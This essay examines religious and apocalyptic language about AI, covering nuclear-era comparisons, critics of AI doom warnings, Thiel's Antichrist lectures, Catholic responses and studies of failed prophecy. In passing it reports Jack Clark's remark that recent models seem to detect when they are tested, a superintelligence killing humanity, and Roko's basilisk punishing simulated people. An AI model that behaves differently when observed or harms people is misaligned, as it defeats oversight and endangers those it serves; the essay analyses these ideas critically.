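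Some of Anders's readers complained that he was using theological words to make a political situation sound more serious than it was. He replied that the religious use of "apocalypse" was the figurative one. Prophets had spoken of the end of the world for centuries, he argued, but nothing had actually threatened to end it until nuclear weapons appeared in 1945 and gave the word its first literal meaning.

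Anders's reply works only if the danger is real. He could take that for granted because nuclear bombs existed and two of them had destroyed cities. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so someone who expects it to kill everyone has to argue that the danger is real before giving the same reply.

Anders also admitted to uncomfortable similarities between himself and St Paul. Both had to persuade people that they were living in a limited period before the end, and both met with scorn. They also had to keep their listeners from concluding that the end would never come because it had not come yet. Such a warning is hard to test, since a year without catastrophe doesn't disprove it. But people could test the claim that nuclear war was possible without waiting for one, because they could count the warheads.

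In a passage from "Commandments in the Atomic Age" reproduced by Aphelis, Anders describes a growing gap between what people can build and what they can imagine. He meant that the people who controlled the bomb could not picture what it would do. Brewer (2026) writes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* that philosophers who study extinction and climate change are now rediscovering Anders. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the gap is wider with AI, because its developers understand it less well than the bomb's designers understood the bomb.

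### Nuclear war and climate change as comparisons

Both religious believers and scientists have used apocalyptic language about nuclear war. The evangelical writer Hal Lindsey's bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) matched biblical prophecies to a coming nuclear war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has run its Doomsday Clock since 1947 and now sets it at 85 seconds to midnight, partly because of rogue AI. Gabriele points out in *Nautilus* that theologians used to be the ones trying to time the end, and that the clock is a purely secular version. The clock's setting is a judgement, not a measurement, but the missiles it was meant to draw attention to existed regardless of the language people used about them.

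Warnings about climate change have also drawn on apocalyptic language. Al Gore has compared watching the news to "a nature hike through the Book of Revelation". Sleigh's *Deciding a date for the end of the world* begins a history of such predictions with a 2017 figure from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which it presents as a 5 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the century. The researchers had given a 5 per cent chance of warming that might pose an existential threat, which is a weaker claim. Their cautious estimate came to sound like a prophecy as people repeated it, but the retelling did not change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Gabriele thinks secular progressives have used less apocalyptic language in recent years, a period in which the planet continued to warm.

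These cases show that apocalyptic language is a poor guide to whether a danger is real, but they can't show that the AI danger is real. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to judge two frightening predictions before they could test either by experience. One was that a chain reaction in uranium would release enormous energy. The other, which Edward Teller raised in 1942, was that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. The second sounded more apocalyptic, but the physicists calculated that it was wrong.

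People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear technology. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison is more exact than it looks, because a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission, and Good's argument requires much the same of each improvement to a machine. Physicists could measure the neutrons, but there are only rough estimates of the corresponding number for AI research.

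### What the critics say

The designer and essayist Ruby Thelot makes the most systematic comparison with Revelation in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which finds six stages in most stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, AI is predicted to free people from them, jobs disappear, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, a few researchers work out how to control it, and abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as expressions of "repressed ancient anxieties".

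This version takes the flawed bodies and the utopia from Kurzweil and Moravec, and the threat to survival from Yudkowsky. Thelot's summary of the pessimists' scenario ends when the machine destroys everybody. Yet the essay later describes the catastrophe as inevitable and as necessary for paradise, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny both claims.

The fifth stage is also very broad. In Thelot's secular version, the higher power can be a change in regulation, or scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. A space agency that found an asteroid heading for Earth and deflected it would therefore fit most of the millenarian pattern. The agency would still be right to act, so fitting the pattern can't be a reason to give a warning less weight in policy.

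Thelot makes a stronger argument in asking who gets to be saved, since the rich would probably be the first to get longer lives and uploaded minds. Thelot adds that existing systems already misidentify Black faces and screen out disabled job applicants. This is a good objection to the optimists' promises, but it has little to do with forecasts that AI will kill everyone, including the rich.

Adam Becker argued in *The Atlantic* that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem, because both make the technology seem immensely powerful. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, reports the argument in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Becker thinks even sincere warners, including Yudkowsky and Soares, help the people they oppose in this way. Emily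 Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) makes a harsher charge, that some who warn of extinction use the danger as advertising.

There is some evidence that warnings about AI have sped up its development. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate the development of human-level AI, because he got people interested in it and helped DeepMind find money. DeepMind did get an introduction to Thiel at the Singularity Institute's conference. Fear of what others would build also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

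A warning can be correct even if it speeds up the technology it warns about. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany might be working on one. The letter was right about the physics, and it helped to start the American bomb programme, which served the interests of people who wanted such a weapon.

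Johnson also draws a comparison with Jonah, whose prediction of destruction made the Ninevites more devoted to the power that threatened them. The example is odd for his purpose because the Ninevites also stopped doing what had put them in danger. An equivalent response to Yudkowsky and Soares would have been for AI companies to close their laboratories.

Becker's point applies better to Amodei, who warns about a product that his company sells. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition worsens the dangers, but insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*,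 the company had earlier suggested a coordinated slowdown or pause loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

These are reasons to want someone other than Anthropic to check its claims, which Amodei's outside evaluators would partly do. The 1987 treaty is a useful model because American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed, so neither side had to believe the other was sincere. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, which is a warning that such arrangements may not last.

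### The closest match

The two AI warnings are closer to conditional prophecy than to Revelation, and closest to the nuclear warnings of Anders's time. They describe a danger that people are creating and could choose not to create, and they include calls for inspectors and laws. They most resemble Revelation when critics combine them with other people's promises of paradise.

Finding the closest precedent for AI extinction warnings doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Anders could point to existing nuclear bombs, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an argument about machines that nobody has built. Amodei can cite an actual attack by AI agents, but he has to extrapolate from it to something much worse.

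It also does not settle what would be enough to prevent the disaster. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that a halt is neither possible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful management is enough and calls even the best current safety practice "woefully inadequate". Governments were unwilling to go as far as Amodei. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back.

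In the Book of Jonah, the king of Nineveh had an easier decision than people facing nuclear weapons or AI, because God could call off the punishment for good. The philosopher Günther Anders thought nuclear danger would never end that way, since people cannot forget how to build the bomb, and each generation would have to put off the catastrophe again. A ban on superintelligence would have the same problem for as long as people knew how to make the chips.

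## Gods, demons and the Antichrist in technologists' language

Technologists often describe AI with words from religion, myth and horror fiction, and critics cite these phrases as evidence that the speakers hold religious beliefs. But in most of the famous cases, the speaker was using an image to explain a technical idea. The investor Peter Thiel is an exception, since his warnings about the Antichrist refer to the enemy of Christ predicted in the Bible.

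### Demons, monsters and gods

Asked about AI at an MIT symposium in October 2014, Elon Musk called it probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared its developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. The image stands for overconfidence about control, but it is misleading in one respect. Demons are malicious, whereas the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would kill people only because it had other uses for the planet.

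A few months earlier, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, had published the essay "Meditations on Moloch". In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Alexander took him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used him as a symbol of coordination failure, in which people each act sensibly but together leave everyone worse off.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, whatever the others do. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all follow it, each loses $1,000 a month to pollution and earns nothing. People in AI safety use "Moloch"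 in this sense for the race between AI companies, whose leaders might each prefer to slow down but expect their rivals to carry on.

Alexander says that Moloch is a figure of speech, and that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge. His remedy looks more religious. He hoped people would build a superintelligence that shared human values and could end destructive competition everywhere, and he gave that hope a god's name too.

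Roko's basilisk comes closer to a religious doctrine, damnation. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the idea on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence would want to have existed sooner, since every day of delay cost lives. It could not change the past, but people could try to predict its behaviour before it existed. If they expected it to punish anyone who had known about it and failed to help build it, some of them would help. The machine might therefore have a reason to carry out such punishment, and it could torment simulations of people who had already died. As in some Christian accounts of hell, the danger falls on those who heard the message and did nothing. Readers later named the idea after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because knowing about the idea was supposed to put a person at risk.

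The argument depends on an unusual decision theory in which a choice can matter because somebody predicted it. One weakness is that the machine would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed, and would have no reason to threaten anyone who ignores such threats. It is also unclear why anyone should fear this machine rather than one that punishes people who did help, an old objection to Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which made it famous. Few people on LessWrong seem to have believed the argument, so it is a poor guide to the community's beliefs, even though it is the image that most resembles a doctrine.

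The shoggoth comes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, in which an alien race breeds shoggoths as shapeless servants and they later rebel. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a tentacled shoggoth with a small smiley face attached. The drawing illustrates two stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, so it can imitate almost any kind of writer. They then use people's ratings to make it behave like a friendly assistant. The smiley face is that trained persona, and the monster is the opaque model underneath. But the drawing also implies, without defending the claim, that the model has a true self behind the persona, and researchers disagree about that.

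The investor Ian Hogarth wrote about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He thought AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, failed to convey how much was at stake. He meant a computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world, a definition that doesn't involve worship. He wanted companies to slow down. Two months later the British government made him chair of its AI taskforce.

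In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech recalling his childhood fear of shapes in his dark bedroom that turned out to be clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He pointed out that developers grow these systems through training rather than designing every part, and that recent models sometimes seem to detect when people are testing them. Both points are about how little developers understand these systems, but "creature" also suggests a living thing with wants of its own. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour.

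Some of the newer images come from opponents. Sankar's "machine god", from October 2026, and the "messianic robot God" that Scott and Klassen described on The Immanent Frame are both insults. A search for talk of an AI god will therefore turn up many people who reject the idea.

### What counting can show

In a 2020 study, Beth Singler examined Twitter posts containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". One traveller used it after getting an empty row on a long-haul flight. Others used it when a platform showed their work to a large audience or an app offered them good jobs. Drawing also on her fieldwork on AI and religion, Singler argued that the posts reflect an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI. The phrase does fit a system that gives out rewards for reasons nobody can see, but people can feel at the mercy of such a system without believing it is a god. The study also can't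 show how common that feeling is, because it sampled only people who used the phrase.

Chereș, Groza and colleagues, in *Prompts and Prayers*, used a larger sample to study what they call "GPTheology", the treatment of chatbots and other AI as semi-divine. They searched six Reddit forums, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity, for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. For each theme, they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums and up to ten comments on each post. After cleaning, 2,051 texts remained. A language model then extracted 7,857 short statements of the "religious or spiritual points" in these texts. The researchers grouped similar statements into 29 trees and named the main clusters after parts of a religion, such as miracles, prophets and rituals.

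In the study, some users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, and some Christians feared an AI Antichrist. One person joked about staying polite to chatbots so that the AI revolution would spare him. The researchers say users' own religious language confirmed that they had not imposed the framing on users. But they had searched for "worship AI", "Church of AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find religious language. Another search phrase, "Singularity is near", is nearly the title of Kurzweil's book. The phrases for prayer and ritual included "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", so somebody who asked a chatbot whether to change jobs could have entered the sample as an example of religious practice.

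As with Geraci's books, a fairer test would need a random sample and a comparison, such as posts about cryptocurrencies or video games. Even that would not show what the writers believe, because people can use religious words without meaning them religiously. Programmers, for example, have called background programs "daemons" since the 1960s, after a thought experiment in physics.

### Jokes, sales lines and creeds

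Technologists use similar religious language for different purposes, as the quotations in Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) illustrate. Altman has called his company's technology "magic intelligence in the sky". He was describing a product that customers reach over the internet, so this was mainly a sales line. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained on a podcast that people who want to build one true AI talk "as if they think they're creating God or something". He was promoting Meta's own AI at the time, so portraying his rivals as religious was also a sales line. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that AI "really is godlike", but he meant it as a warning. He wants the public to understand the risks and press politicians to act.

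Kurzweil is the clearest example of a technologist whose religious language expresses a creed. When the reporter asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", explaining that his ideas about future technology affect how he feels about being here and what he does. His answer supports the claim that belief about AI functions as a religion, but only for one man. Hogarth could replace "God-like" with his own definition and keep his argument, whereas Kurzweil couldn't drop the religious language without leaving out something he believes about his life.

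Geraci, who described his three features of apocalypticism before the AI boom, told the Associated Press that the language has changed little since then but is now everywhere. He thinks money is part of the reason. Twenty years ago the fantasy made little money, he said, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". That is a reason to check Altman's forecasts against those of experts with nothing to sell. Money doesn't explain Hinton's warnings, which he began issuing after he left Google. Geraci also suggests that people are inherently religious, and that technologists who have rejected ordinary religion look for transcendence in AI. This idea is harder to test, because it could make almost any enthusiasm count as religion.

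Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who fears AI himself, makes the comparison. More than 33,000 people signed a 2023 open letter he helped organise, which asked companies to pause the training of powerful systems. He calls the race between some companies a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", and says the scientific case for Kurzweil's kind of transhumanism is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. But he also cites religious texts and Greek myths as warnings about what happens when humans play god. The objection to the race doesn't depend on either comparison, since the companies could be reckless even if everyone in them thought of AI as ordinary software.

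### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, where Sankar works. Sankar dismisses AI safety as disguised theology, while Thiel openly uses his own theology to attack it. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Thiel agreed that Christians have a duty to watch for signs of the Antichrist. He described Nero, and perhaps Napoleon, as earlier types of the Antichrist, a person who wants to dominate the world.

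In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. They were off the record, but recordings reached several newspapers. Thiel may not have minded, since *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) reports that he told his audience secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick if you want everybody to hear about something".

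Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) summarizes the argument Thiel makes in four lectures. Thiel thinks the Antichrist will come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He expects people who fear nuclear war, climate change or AI to want protection. No single country can protect them from dangers that cross borders, so they will accept a world government strong enough to stop dangerous research everywhere. The Antichrist will promise them "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and use that government to take over the world.

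Thiel said in his opening lecture on 15 September that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but that now he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In his second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Thiel had himself begun funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*.

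In the third lecture, Thiel said parts of an "Antichrist-like system" were already in place: tax treaties, financial surveillance, sanctions, and the SWIFT network that banks use for international payments. He complained that hiding one's money had become quite difficult. He did not offer a formula for resistance, and in the final lecture he stressed that people have choices to make. He also described the United States as the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, a Greek word in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds the Antichrist back.

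Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe gave the history behind this argument in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in November 2025. They begin with Francis Bacon. Noble presents Bacon as a Christian reformer, and transhumanists present him as a founder of the Enlightenment, but Thiel and Wolfe suspect that he was secretly an atheist. They read *New Atlantis*, his story about an island of scientists, as a plan for a world empire under the Antichrist. Much of their evidence is wordplay. For example, they translate the island's name, Bensalem, as "son of peace" or "son of safety".

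Bacon's Antichrist gains power through science, so Thiel and Wolfe have to explain why the modern one opposes it. They think the reason is nuclear weapons, because people wanted to stop science once it had produced a way to end the world. Their main illustration is the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack and kills millions of people in New York so that the superpowers will unite. They say a Christian who is asked to choose between the Antichrist and Armageddon answers "Neither" and prays for new miracles and new technologies. That leaves open what a government should do about a dangerous technology in the meantime.

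The argument also has a secular form. Rulers have often gained emergency powers by pointing to a threat, and a world government that abused such powers could be impossible to remove. The views of Thiel's targets give his argument some support. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if a technology made mass destruction easy, preventing it might require intensive surveillance and effective global governance, and Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban that states would enforce by military action if necessary. But both men want to stop particular dangers, not all science.

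Whether the secular argument works depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Thiel said in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that AI was probably about as important as the internet in the late 1990s. If so, a ban would give up freedom for very little safety, but Yudkowsky would say that Thiel is assuming there is little danger. The argument also depends on whether a treaty has to grow into a world government. Since 1997, international inspectors have checked chemical plants for banned weapons in most of the world's countries, and this has not led to a world government. Monitoring AI chips could be more intrusive, because far more people have legitimate uses for them.

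The biblical argument also has a problem. In Paul's letter, people say "peace and safety" just before sudden destruction arrives, and readers usually take the passage as a warning against false confidence. Yudkowsky tells people that they are in mortal danger, so the phrase fits someone who reassures the public about AI at least as well as it fits him.

### The Catholic replies

In March 2026 Thiel repeated the lectures at a private venue in Rome, near the Vatican. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, called Thiel "a political theologian operating at the very heart of the Silicon Valley ecosystem". Benanti saw Thiel's theories as a radical form of Western individualism, competition and faith in progress. According to *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026),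 he also compared the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change". *Avvenire*, the newspaper of the Italian bishops, ran an article saying that Thiel does not believe humanity can be redeemed and would replace democracy with rule by a wealthy elite.

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who works in the Vatican's department for culture, wrote the fullest of these replies, *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026). He accepts that technology could become an instrument of total control and that leaders can use the word "peace" to hide injustice. He also praises Thiel for taking biblical apocalyptic seriously. But he thinks Thiel treats Revelation as a tool for analysing geopolitics, when its purpose is to unveil God. He says Thiel's version leaves out prayer, the Church as a community and, above all, the poor.

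Spadaro objects on political grounds that Thiel's remedies would make the disaster he fears more likely. Thiel favours faster technology, less regulation and competition between states, yet he invests in AI and helped to found a company that builds surveillance systems, which a tyrant would need. Spadaro adds that firms selling such systems benefit from a divided and competitive world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, similarly complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel's interests are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that he is wrong, any more than Altman's income shows that AGI is far away. The objection about surveillance is stronger, because it would hold even if Thiel had no money in the business.

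Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian who introduced Thiel to the *katechon* theories of the Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt, now opposes Thiel's use of them. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) rejects the idea that Christians need a political power to protect them from the Antichrist. He traces the *katechon* to archaic religion older than Christianity. He also argues that René Girard, the philosopher who taught Thiel at Stanford, feared a new union of church and state and thought sincere Christian faith was a sufficient restraint.

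Cesarale and Pasquinelli, who write from the left, go further than the theologians and claim that Thiel's Antichrist is a code word for China. They also write that nobody needs to recover the content of his lectures to know what he discussed. But Thiel spent so much of the lectures on American taxes, Bostrom and the Book of Revelation that ignoring their content is a poor way to interpret him. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He urges readers to "consider the source" and points to Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump, but a good record as an investor is weak evidence about the meaning of Paul's letters.

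Thiel and Wolfe returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things, which claims that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and only hinted at it until he was old. They quote a 2018 interview in which Benedict spoke of the "spiritual power of Antichrist", and conclude that he suspected the theologian Hans Küng, who had campaigned for a shared global ethic and died in 2021. Benedict's words show that he thought the Antichrist's power was at work, but Christians can say that of any period, since the first letter of John already speaks of many antichrists. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel has misunderstood Benedict altogether.

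Lichtenberg presents this essay as an attack on people who regulate technology, but Thiel and Wolfe mention AI only once in it, in a list of dangers that young people fear. The attack on AI safety comes from the lectures. Lichtenberg also cites reports that Thiel now counts Pope Leo XIV among the Antichrist's unwitting helpers because the pope is open to regulating AI.

### Revelation in the pulpit

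Some pastors also take the prophecies literally, and fear AI more than its regulators. Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, opened a recent sermon with the Book of Revelation and told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". He told Mint that members' questions had prompted the sermon. In about 50 years of preaching, he said, he had heard more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy. This is one pastor's impression of a church with around 150 members, but it suggests that churchgoers as well as pastors can want an end-times reading of AI.

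Such readings rarely depend on how AI works. *Religion*, a story in The Week about Thiel's lectures, quotes the historian Matthew Avery Sutton, who calls the Antichrist "a protean figure cobbled together from obscure biblical passages". In one of those passages, Revelation 13, nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. In the 1980s some American Christians thought the mark was the supermarket barcode. Thiel connects the passage with financial surveillance and international payments. Chereș and colleagues found a popular post on r/Christianity that linked the fusion of human brains with AI to the Antichrist and a cashless society.

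## What studies of millenarian movements predict about AI believers

Scholars of religion have often studied groups that expected the end of the world, and critics draw on this work to predict what AI believers will do if superintelligence doesn't arrive on time. The prediction is useful only if AI believers resemble those groups and the scholars described the groups correctly, and both assumptions are doubtful.

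### Sorting the believers

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn studied medieval European sects that expected paradise on earth. He said millenarians imagine salvation as collective (the faithful will enjoy it together), terrestrial (in this world rather than in heaven), imminent (soon and sudden), total (making life perfect rather than merely better) and miraculous (with supernatural help).

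Kurzweil's singularity matches Cohn's list fairly well. It would transform life for everybody, starting on earth, by 2045. It is less sudden than Cohn's millennium, because Kurzweil expects a smooth exponential curve, and it isn't miraculous, because engineers would build it. Treating a superintelligence as a substitute for the supernatural helper, as a critic might, would make any sufficiently powerful machine count as a miracle. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die doesn't fit the list at all, because Cohn was describing a kind of salvation.

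Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion at Loyola University New Orleans, divides millennialists into two types. Catastrophic millennialists think humanity is so corrupt that the present world has to be destroyed before the chosen can be saved. Progressive millennialists think people can bring about the new world gradually by cooperating with a divine or superhuman plan. Most AI utopians are closest to the progressive type, and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has much the same role in their beliefs as the superhuman plan.

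The folklorist Daniel Wojcik's term "avertive apocalypticism" fits people who warn of extinction better than Wessinger's catastrophic type, which requires a salvation after the disaster. Wojcik's term means the belief that people can prevent an imminent apocalypse, for example by prayer or ritual. But if a treaty on AI chips counts as a way of preventing one, so does a treaty on nuclear missiles, and the term would also cover many diplomats who negotiate arms control.

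James Hughes, a sociologist who had directed the World Transhumanist Association, applied these types to technology in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats" (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He treated them as biases that can distort anyone's judgement of a catastrophic risk. Hopeful people may underrate the danger, fatalists may see no point in acting, and messianic people may exaggerate what their small group can do. Hughes didn't infer that the risks were imaginary. His approach is more useful than a label because researchers can check their own work for these biases.

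Many people with strong views about AI fit none of these types. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to spread over decades. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, and works to reduce it as an engineer works on reactor safety, isn't expecting a new world either.

### The flood that did not come

The best-known prediction about failed prophecy comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the social psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said beings from space had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers just before it. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe her.

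Festinger and his colleagues expected the failure to strengthen the group's belief. They reasoned that a follower who has lost his job over a prophecy can't undo the sacrifice or deny that the flood never came. The conflict between his belief and the facts is painful, and Festinger called this cognitive dissonance. The follower can relieve it by finding an excuse for the failure and then persuading other people, since each convert makes the belief seem more plausible.

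They said this would happen only under five conditions, which *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists. Members must hold the belief deeply and have acted on it in ways that are hard to reverse. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and the evidence that it failed must be undeniable. Members also need support from fellow believers.

According to the book, events went as the psychologists had predicted. Early on 21 December Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Followers who had avoided reporters now telephoned them with the news.

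If Festinger was right, some believers should promote their beliefs more after a predicted date for superintelligence passes without it. Some AI researchers clearly meet his conditions of commitment and social support, because they have resigned from well-paid jobs and made friends who share their fears. But a forecast that gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 wouldn't be clearly disproved if it hadn't arrived by then, so Festinger's prediction wouldn't apply.

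### What the archives show

Festinger's account of the group is in doubt. Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher with a doctorate in political science, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he argues that the group recruited energetically before the predicted date and fell apart soon after it.

Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's most important follower, sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Martin had also been trying to win over local high-school students, and her neighbours had complained. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of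 proselytizing".

The book's own text also raises doubts. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her prediction to a man who came to her door selling cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The psychologists counted the first conversation as part of a period with little recruiting, but the second as an example of the new zeal.

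Kelly found little sign of zeal after the flood failed to come. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She taught for decades under another name, but none of the 24 volumes of her teachings compiled by later followers defends the prediction or the message that cancelled it.

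The observers had also influenced what they were studying. Martin's group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his supposed doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from space. With that much interference, nobody can tell what the group would have done by itself.

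Kelly also says the psychologists knew their main claims were false. His evidence for this is much weaker than his evidence that they interfered.

Others think Kelly goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for its article *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and Laughead's belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that Festinger's theory was about the prophecy, and that many people who had never heard of Martin believed in UFOs.

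He is less convincing when he says that Martin recanted. In the same magazine article, Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which is a reinterpretation rather than an admission of error. Thirty years later Martin was still publishing messages about raging fires and floods. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) quotes one that gives no date, so she seems to have stopped predicting when the catastrophe would come but still expected it.

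The case also doesn't settle whether cognitive dissonance exists. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones reply that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify, or that any increase would last forever. One study Harmon-Jones cites is a 1975 experiment in which Daniel Batson had high-school students declare their belief in Christ, then gave them a fake report that undermined it. The believers who accepted the report as true said afterwards that their faith was stronger. However, Experimental History's *I swear the UFO is coming any minute* cites a recent failure to replicate a basic dissonance effect. Whatever the laboratory results, Martin's group is no longer good evidence that a movement grows when its prophecy fails.

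### How groups explain a failure

Forty years before Kelly, J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, rejected the claim about recruiting. He thinks outsiders overrate the importance of predictions to a group, because its broader beliefs, rituals and friendships also hold it together.

Melton finds that groups usually deny that the prophecy failed. They decide that the event took place invisibly, a process he calls spiritualization. In 1844, for example, about 50,000 followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return. When he didn't, Miller admitted the mistake, but few of his followers did. One of them, Hiram Edson, concluded that on the appointed day Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven instead of coming to earth. This explanation, which nobody could check, became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventists.

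Members also comfort each other and renew their commitment, which Melton calls reaffirmation. He describes about 135 Pentecostals who spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had been victorious, and they said yes. They reread their prophecies, decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and made no extra effort to win converts.

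Balch and his colleagues observed a small Baha'i sect in Montana whose leaders, Leland Jensen and Neal Chase, made twenty failed predictions between 1979 and 1995. Chase announced that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. Three months later, terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase found the phrase "a season and a time" in the Book of Daniel and took a season to mean three months. He said he had been right to the second, and later claimed a perfect record of prediction.

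But the predictions also became smaller and vaguer. Members built fallout shelters in 1980 and had dismantled them by 1986. From 1993 the leaders added disclaimers before each date, as ordinary members had already done for years. Balch and colleagues conclude that such habits let members dismiss the predictions and get on with their lives while still professing loyalty. This response is quieter than the one Festinger expected, and probably more common among people who hear a new date every year.

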